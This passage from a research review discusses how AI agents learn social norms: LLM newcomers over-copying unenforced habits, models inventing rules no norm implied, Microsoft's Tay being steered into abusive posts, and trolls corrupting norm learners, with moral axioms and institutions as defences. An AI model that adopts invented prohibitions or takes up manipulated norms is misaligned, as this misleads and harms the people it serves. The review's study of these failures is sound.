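Some of these failures occur in carrying out a rule, not in finding it. The success rate was 61% for norms that required only a small insertion, such as a symbol, and 32% for norms that applied to the whole message. The modules satisfied "at least" rules about repeated words 42% of the time but "exactly" rules only 17% of the time, though an exact number is hardly more difficult to state. A model may have learned that a word must appear exactly twice but miscount when writing the message.

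Other differences are unrelated to the rule's complexity. With Qwen3, Direct Edit followed the norm of opening messages with an invented word 62% of the time when the word was "gramblix", but only 1.6% of the time when it was "zorbax". A person who had noticed the pattern would find both words equally easy, which suggests that the model was not applying a general idea such as "begin with the word the other agents begin with".

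### Copying what nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members of the community habits that nobody enforced. For example, if the norm was to include a smiley face, one member might also write everything in lower case. They counted how often the newcomer copied any of these habits.

The newcomers that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, where the norm required a lightning bolt, the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message needed the bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", and it made up a purpose for each, such as stars for secondary points. In another, where the norm required a star, the Contrastive module inferred that messages must include "velmish".

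When Direct Edit copied a habit, it was doing what the researchers had asked, because its instructions are to make the message consistent with past conversations. The Theory of Mind module's mistakes are more informative, because its prompt told it to look for features that appear in *every* message from the community, and one member's habit does not. However, it received the members' messages without labels showing who had written each one, which made it harder to recognise a habit as personal. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which compare the community's messages with the newcomer's, copied less than Infer + Edit, but still copied a good deal.

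Copying everything is also hard to unlearn in this community, because it works. A message with the bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish" satisfies the norm, so the others reply, and the newcomer gets no sign that three of the four were unnecessary. It could find out by leaving out one feature at a time. The others would refuse to answer only when the bolt was missing, so four messages would be enough, and the newcomer has up to 150 rounds. But the modules' prompts contain instructions to find a rule and edit messages to fit it, not to run such experiments. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future designs should check whether the community would have rejected a message without a given feature.

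The researchers also tested habits that put the newcomer at a disadvantage if it copied them. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied the sonnet would have little room left for an answer. Accuracy and norm-following both dropped steeply with nearly every module and model, and both fell by more than half with Gemma 4. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with children, some of whom copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

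They infer that the models kept copying, because scores dropped most for the modules and models that had copied most before. That is the most likely explanation, but a sonnet is also much more striking than a star, and might distract a model from the norm even if the model did not copy it. Counting the sonnets the newcomers wrote would give better evidence than the fall in their scores.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

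*NormGym* reports a similar test with an apparently opposite result. For eight norms that Sol had followed perfectly, the researchers gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight. The main text reports that Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, and concludes that simple imitation does not explain its success.

The appendix shows, however, that performance fell on the two remaining norms, which forbid using a particular door. In one of these cases, the other agents paused after every move. Sol took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door.

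The six successes are also weaker evidence about copying than they seem. For norms about how or when to move, the extra habit was that all the other agents left by the same door. But the newcomer's task specifies which door it must use, so copying the others would make it fail unless its assigned door was the same one. For the other norms, the extra habit was to pause after every move. A newcomer that copied the pauses would take about twice as long, but it could still get a perfect score if it finished within 100 steps, because joint success counts only goals and violations. Sol's written guesses are therefore the main evidence that it ignored the pauses.

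The strongest models also look most like the newcomers in the debate when they write down their guesses. The researchers split each model's final guess into separate rules. Of Opus 5's rules, 43% were inventions that nothing in the norm implied, and another 29% only repeated the model's instructions. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. Only 34% of Sol's rules were fully or partly correct. An agent can score well with such beliefs because an imaginary ban usually causes no more than a detour. The inventions would matter much more if the agent taught the norm to a colleague or corrected somebody who walked through one of its imaginary zones.

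Still, there are reasons to expect less copying in the café. A red cross marks one move by one agent, whereas a refusal in the debate covers a whole message with dozens of features. Copying also takes time in the café, while adding a star to a message takes almost no effort. Sol had already learned the eight norms perfectly, so the test could not show how habits affect a learner that is still struggling.

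The debate study's modules also ran on much weaker models than Sol. Small models may be especially prone to copying whatever is in front of them. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that models with 0.14 to 1.7 billion parameters tend to repeat an action they have just seen fail, largely because the failed action is written in their context. But the debate study's models are several times larger, and among them the better norm-followers copied more. Perhaps they were better at reproducing whatever they saw, including the norm. An informative next step would be to run the debate with Sol or Opus 5 in the modules, and to run the café's test for copying with norms that these models find hard.

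### What the two communities leave out

Both studies make learning easier than it would be in a hospital. The norms never change, and the other agents follow a script or a stated rule. In the café, every violation brings an immediate, public penalty, so a learner could conclude that any unpunished move was allowed. On a ward, most violations pass without comment, sometimes because nurses are too busy to object. A robot that failed to learn from 173 unambiguous moves seems unlikely to do better there.

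The studies make learning harder in another respect, because their norms are pointless and the newcomer can't use a rule's purpose to work out what the rule is. Hospital norms mostly have purposes, such as privacy or hygiene, and a model that knows about these could guess a good deal about a rule from one frown. The scores may therefore underestimate how well a model would learn a new rule that made sense. Testing this would need unfamiliar rules that are useful in an invented setting, such as a café where a certain floor tile is slippery on odd-numbered turns.

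Neither community tests whether a newcomer can learn how strongly the group demands a norm. In the café, an agent loses 20 points for any violation, whether it used the wrong door or moved on the wrong turn, and in the debate the only sanction is a refusal. A newcomer can learn what the group enforces, but the penalties don't distinguish minor offences from serious ones. The newcomer also cannot sanction others, although *NormGym* cites an account of normative competence that includes knowing when to do so.

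The scores will also soon be out of date. Opus 5 did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have released newer models since the tests. Overall scores would not show whether those models have learned to use other agents' behaviour or have only become better at learning from their own mistakes. To find that out, the researchers would have to repeat the analysis of what changes the models' guesses, preferably with a memory that records everyone's penalties.

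A newcomer in either community can also trust every sanction it sees. The red cross never appears by mistake, and the debaters never refuse to answer out of spite. No one tries to teach the newcomer a false rule or enforces a real but harmful one.

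## Which teachers and which norms should a learner accept?

A learner that readily picks up any norm can just as readily pick up a bad one. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversations with people on Twitter. In less than a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Users could tell Tay to repeat their words, so the episode is weaker evidence about learning than people often suppose. But a system that did learn its norms from those users would hardly have behaved better.

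A learner can pick up bad behaviour even from teachers who mean no harm. If it copied the average student, it could learn to cheat, which is Olson and Forbus's example of a behaviour that is common but condemned.

### Whom children learn from

In *Young children's selective learning of rule games from reliable and unreliable models* (2009), Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello introduced preschoolers to one adult who had been getting things right and another who had been getting them wrong. From the age of four, children tended to learn a new game from the reliable adult. They also objected when someone else played it differently, so they apparently regarded the reliable adult's way as the correct one.

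Group membership also affects whom children learn from. Kinzler, Corriveau and Harris (2011), in *Children's selective trust in native-accented speakers*, had preschoolers listen to one adult with a local accent and one with a foreign accent. Each adult then silently showed a different use for an unfamiliar object, and the children preferred the local speaker's use. An accent is fairly good evidence of whether someone knows the local customs, though poor evidence of whether they understand a tool.

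Children also notice whom other people watch. In *Prestige-biased cultural learning* (2012), Chudek, Heller and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds two adults. Bystanders watched one adult for ten seconds and ignored the other. The odds that a child would copy the watched adult were more than twice the odds of copying the ignored one. In a second experiment, bystanders watched an adult use tools. That adult then had more influence on how children used tools, but not on which foods they chose.

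An artificial agent could use all three cues, but people could exploit some of them. Online attention, for example, is easy to fake. A preference for locals would also make a hospital robot discount an experienced nurse from abroad. A record of being right is the best of the three cues if the agent can tell who was right. Olson avoids this problem by setting every speaker's reliability to 0.9 by hand, and leaves methods for a system to estimate reliability itself to later research.

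An agent could screen speakers by checking what they say against norms it is already sure of. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in ten is a troll, and that when discussing such a norm, trolls contradict it 80% of the time and honest users 5% of the time. After one contradiction, the probability that the user is a troll rises from 10% to 64%, and after a second it rises to about 97%. The agent could then ignore what this user says about norms it doesn't yet know. A troll could get around the check by giving correct answers for a week first. The check would also misjudge honest people from elsewhere if it included local customs, so the agent should use only norms that nearly everyone shares.

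### When a group misreads itself

A learner with honest, well-informed teachers can still go wrong if the whole group is mistaken about what its members think. Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most people in a group privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it.

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993) describes an example among students at Princeton University. On average, students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed other students were. Over a term, the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly attributed to everyone else, though the women's did not.

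The mistake is easy to make because students see each other drink but don't see each other's private doubts. A robot that watched the parties would make it too, and asking students what people there expect would only confirm it. The robot would have to ask each student, preferably in private, both "Would you mind if somebody didn't drink?" and "Would the others mind?" Answers to the first question show how little support the norm has and how quickly it might collapse if students told each other their views. Answers to the second help predict how students will behave as long as they misjudge each other. Anyone who surveys a community to give a robot its first norms should therefore ask both questions.

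### Moral axioms against bad teachers

Psychologists who study moral development ask people whether an act would be all right if an authority allowed it. People tend to drop their objection to a boy entering the girls' bathroom, but they still say a child must not hit his brother. In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) wanted an artificial learner to make the same distinction, so that people could teach it customs but could not persuade it to be cruel.

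Their earlier system learns norms from English sentences. They added five *moral axioms*, which are norms that the system never revises. Four prohibit harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and keeping them from resources. The fifth is an obligation to help. The system judges an act as follows.

1. It combines what people have told it about the act and works out what the group believes. It counts a belief as established when the midpoint between the belief's support and its plausibility is at least 0.9.
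2. It also checks whether the axioms apply, using general knowledge. For example, it knows that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming it. Since harming an agent is forbidden, so is kicking a dog.
3. If the axioms give a verdict, the system adopts it, however many people have said the opposite. If they don't, it adopts the group's belief.

For the test, the researchers took 109 norms from studies of moral development, 34 of them moral and 75 conventional. They reversed every norm to create an "Inverted World", where people teach that one should hit others, talk back to teachers and eat with one's fingers. The system was supposed to reject the reversed moral norms and accept the reversed conventions. The table shows how often it did so.

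| Norms taught in reverse | Number | Correct without axioms | Correct with axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Moral obligations | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Conventions | 75 | 75 | 74 |

The one convention it refused to learn was talking back to a teacher, which it classified as harm.

The obligations failed for a logical reason. A ban on harming forbids every particular way of harming, but a duty to help does not require every particular way of helping, since nobody can help everyone in every way at once. The system therefore could not derive "help this injured person" from "help others", and it accepted the Inverters' instruction not to help. Olson and Forbus suggest writing more specific obligations, or having the system work out what would happen if nobody helped. If the injured person would come to harm, a prohibition might cover the failure to help.

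The perfect score on prohibitions depends on a lot of preparation. When the original studies disagreed about whether an act was a moral matter or a convention, the researchers changed the label to fit their axioms. They also added missing concepts to the knowledge base by hand. For a later version of the test, which used seven axioms and produced the same scores, Olson added 120 facts and 20 rules. The experiment is good evidence that an axiom can block bad teaching once the system has recognised the kind of act, but much weaker evidence that the system would recognise harm in a case nobody had prepared it for.

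A troll could also exploit the system's reliance on general knowledge. If the system learns facts from the same people who teach it norms, one who can't persuade it that hurting dogs is fine might persuade it that kicks don't hurt them. The system would then keep the axiom but not apply it to kicking dogs.

### Who chose the axioms?

Olson defends axioms with a story about Gullible Joe, who believes whatever his friends tell him. As a joke, they tell him that the moon is made of cheese. Even if this turned out to be true, Joe would have been right only by luck, because he would have believed it either way. Similarly, a learner that accepts "do not harm" from good teachers would have accepted the opposite from bad ones. Joe could check his belief by examining the moon, but no instrument can detect that an act is wrong. Olson therefore concludes that an agent can support one norm only with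 a more basic one, and must eventually stop at axioms.

An obvious objection is that the axioms came from people too, so the agent now depends on its programmers instead of its users. In an earlier paper, Olson described axioms as norms that "we humans collectively agree upon". In the dissertation, Olson answers that a small set of very abstract norms depends less on the outlook of any one society. Olson adds that the people choosing them should do so as if they didn't know what position they would occupy in society, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Olson admits that this may not fully answer the objection.

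People agree more easily on abstract axioms, but much of the disagreement then moves to what counts as harm or who counts as an agent. Olson and Forbus mention a Brahmin belief that eating chicken after a funeral is wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. They want their system to reject this as a moral norm, though it could accept it as a custom. A believer could agree with all their axioms and still object, because the dispute is about what happens to souls. The system also protects dogs only because somebody entered dogs as agents. In a slave-owning society, the people building the knowledge base might have agreed that harming agents is wrong but not entered slaves as agents.

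Axioms can also conflict. A surgeon has a duty to cure the patient but can often do so only by cutting, which the axiom against harm forbids. Olson and Forbus see some value in the contradiction because it reveals a dilemma that somebody should examine. Olson later suggests that such a system might do better to give reasons for and against an act and leave the judgment to a person. That would be safer in surgery but less useful against trolls, because somebody would have to read the reasons before the robot acted.

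### A starting set and local correction

Malle and colleagues also want an agent to start with some norms, but they would give it many more and let it revise them. In their "hybrid" proposal, researchers identify the legal, moral and social norms that matter for a particular role in a particular community, such as an assistant in a nursing home. They store each norm with the contexts it applies in and how strongly it demands compliance. The agent then updates the set as it learns from the people around it, and asks for advice when necessary. In 2019, Malle and colleagues considered this the safest and most effective approach for the foreseeable future.

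This is more practical than a handful of axioms, since an agent that knows only that it must not harm anyone would know very little about how to behave in a nursing home. But again somebody has to choose the starting set. Malle and colleagues leave that choice to science, but surveys can only show which norms a nursing home has, not which ones it ought to keep. If the staff routinely talk about residents as if they weren't in the room, an accurate survey might record this as acceptable, even though the residents would have good reason to object. The underlying difficulty, which *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) describes, is that people have not settled their moral disagreements, so researchers often have no clearly labelled examples of right and wrong for a machine to learn from.

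Malle and colleagues acknowledge that some teachers will be bad or will deliberately try to corrupt an agent, and they mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay. They reply that children face the same danger, and we must trust communities to make up for some teachers' failings and correct an agent's mistakes.

The comparison with children is only partly reassuring. Parents choose most of the people a small child meets, and the child learns over years, whereas thousands of strangers could talk to Tay on its first day. Tay's community did not correct it, so Microsoft had to step in. Local correction needs somebody who sees the mistake, knows that it is one and is willing to object. A robot working alone with one confused patient may have no such person nearby. If the whole ward has slipped into a bad habit, the staff will correct the robot for not following it.

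The proposal would be stronger if it made the more serious starting norms harder to change. The robot could let the staff change how it greets people after a few remarks, but require approval from outside the ward before it relaxed a rule about restraining patients. It would learn some good changes slowly, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for making the serious norms hard to corrupt.

### Consulting an institution

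Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell favour an approach that does not depend on developers choosing the norms. People who are unsure what their group allows can often consult an institution that decides, such as a court or a council of elders, and an artificial agent could learn to do the same. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, Hadfield gives the example of a robot that has to carry boxes across a room. Its designer can't list every obstacle, but a person hired for the job wouldn't need a list, because they would know their employer didn't want them to knock things over.

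Trivedi and colleagues, in *Altared Environments*, argue that nobody can write down all of a society's norms, which are disputed and keep changing. They add that AI developers have no legitimate authority to choose among those norms. They therefore propose making agents *normatively competent*, able to recognise, follow and help sustain whatever system of norms a group has. AI2050's *Community Perspective* describes Hadfield's aim similarly, as AI that can seek out the relevant classifications of behaviour in any social setting.

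The theory comes from Hadfield and Barry Weingast (2012). In their model, a *classification institution* tells everyone which acts are punishable, and ordinary members of the group do most of the punishing. The institution may be no more than shared opinion. But if everyone looks to one recognised authority, the group can keep cooperating when its circumstances or its members change, because people know where to find the current rule.

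*Altared Environments* uses a version of Vinitsky and colleagues' berry game, in which the group does best by planting a single colour. Any agent can zap another, which takes 10 points from the target. The experiment compares three conditions.

- With free sanctioning, a zap neither earns nor loses the attacker anything.
- With a hidden rule, an agent gains 10 points for zapping one that is not marked as a planter of red berries, and loses 10 for zapping one that is.
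- With an altar, the rewards are the same, but a patch in the middle of the map also displays a red berry. An agent that steps on the patch keeps the image in its memory.

The groups with the altar earned the most from berries after penalties for being zapped, and the groups with free sanctioning earned the least. Under both the hidden rule and the altar, trained agents got over 95% of the berries to be one colour. With the altar, they also punished offenders more often as training went on. Under the hidden rule, they largely stopped punishing, and more of them planted nothing or planted the wrong colour.

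The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the agents learned to consult the altar. The altar always displayed red in these experiments, and the program always rewarded agents for punishing those who had not planted red, so an agent could have learned the rule from its rewards without looking at the altar. Switching the altar to green after training would test this. Agents that had learned to treat the altar as an authority would start punishing those who planted red, while agents that had only learned to favour red would carry on as before.

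The altar is also never wrong, and nobody disputes its authority. But real institutions can classify cruelty as lawful, and an altar in the Inverted World would display the wrong rules. Consulting an institution works best when people mainly need to agree, as with the colour of the berries, or when they have accepted a procedure for settling their differences. It protects people less well against a bad regime, and a few fixed axioms would help there.

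Institutions also rule on only a small part of everyday life. *Learning societal values from law* proposes turning legal texts and decisions into training signals for AI. An agent could learn a good deal about negligence or privacy this way, but a hospital robot would find no statute on how long to wait after knocking.

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that institutions need aligning as well as AI systems. In their example, a user wants meaningful connection with other people, which the platform measures as daily active users and the market measures as quarterly revenue. An AI system could serve the platform's goals perfectly and still leave the user scrolling compulsively. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) likewise hold in *Institutional AI* that developers can't assess a system's alignment apart from the environment it acts in.

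Edelman and colleagues list normatively competent agents as one of five uses for *thick models of value*. These are structured descriptions that distinguish values and shared norms from passing tastes, addictions and social pressure, and that include the reasons for those values and norms. A ranking of someone's preferences can't make this distinction, because it treats an evening of compulsive scrolling the same as an evening of scrolling that the person was glad to have spent that way. Values written as plain text leave too much to the model's interpretation. For example, moderation systems have banned members of minorities for using slurs they had reclaimed. These are good reasons to want a better format, but Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

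### Roles, disagreement and change

The right teacher often depends on the learner's role. A new nurse should learn when to enter a patient's room from other nurses, not from visitors. Finding the right teacher is harder for a delivery robot because nobody else on the ward has its role. Nurses read patients' charts as part of their work, but that doesn't mean the robot may look at one as it passes. The robot will learn what nurses do by watching them, but someone will need to tell it which of their norms apply to robots.

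Communities also disagree, and averaging their views does not help. Suppose one patient's family expects doctors to give a serious diagnosis to the eldest son first, while another family would be outraged if anyone heard it before the patient. A robot that pooled their views would learn that opinion was divided, but not whom to tell first in either case. Olson's system handles this well because it combines speakers' statements only for a group that somebody has defined, and it can hold contradictory moral codes at once. The robot must still decide whose norm applies, and the hospital's policy and the patient's own wishes should count for more than what most people in the hospital think.

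When norms change, a learner has to trade off adapting quickly against resisting manipulation. Suppose a robot at a hospital reception desk has seen 1,000 greetings, 900 of them with a handshake, when the hospital stops handshakes to prevent infection. After 200 more greetings without handshakes, 75% of all the greetings it has seen still include one. If the robot remembered only the last 100 greetings, that figure would already be 0%, but pranksters could also change its norms in an afternoon by supplying 100 examples of their own. A notice from the hospital avoids this trade-off if the robot can check that the notice is genuine. The robot can then change the handshake rule at once and keep using its long memory for anything that hasn't been announced.

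Most changes in norms happen without an announcement, and the first people to reject an old norm look just like people who break it. Edelman and colleagues want models that can distinguish changes people would endorse on reflection from changes produced by pressure or manipulation. Their example is the rejection of slavery, which would look like an arbitrary shift in taste in a record of preferences. A learner that trusted only the majority would have sided with the slave owners for as long as they were the majority. To avoid this, it would need to weigh the reformers' reasons, but few methods that learn norms from behaviour or sanctions record reasons.

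### When to ask

Asking can resolve many of these uncertainties, but an agent that asks about everything is a nuisance. A simple rule is to ask when the expected loss from acting on the best guess is greater than the burden of asking. This rule assumes that someone available knows the answer and will give it honestly.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for interrupting a nurse to ask whether it must knock at a certain door. It thinks there is a 10% chance that it must. It would lose 20 points for failing to knock when it should and 0.5 for knocking needlessly. Its expected loss is 2 points if it walks in and 0.45 if it knocks. The robot should therefore knock without asking, even though it thinks knocking is probably unnecessary.

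Now suppose a caller who says he is a patient's brother wants to know whether she is on the ward. The robot estimates a 50% chance that she would want him told. It would lose 50 points for telling him against her wishes and 20 for turning him away when she wanted him told. Saying nothing is the better guess, but it still has an expected loss of 10 points, so the robot should ask. It should ask the patient, because the caller has an interest in the answer and the nurse might be guessing too.

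Malle and colleagues suggest that an agent about to pursue a goal could also compare it with the duties it knows for that setting and, if none matches, say so and ask for clarification. This would catch some requests from bad teachers before the agent acted on them, as long as the agent asked someone other than the person who made the request.

Questions are most valuable early, since one answer can settle many later cases. They are also useful for learning prohibitions, which are hard to learn by watching. An emergency may leave no time for questions, so the agent should find out beforehand what it may do when someone's safety is at stake.
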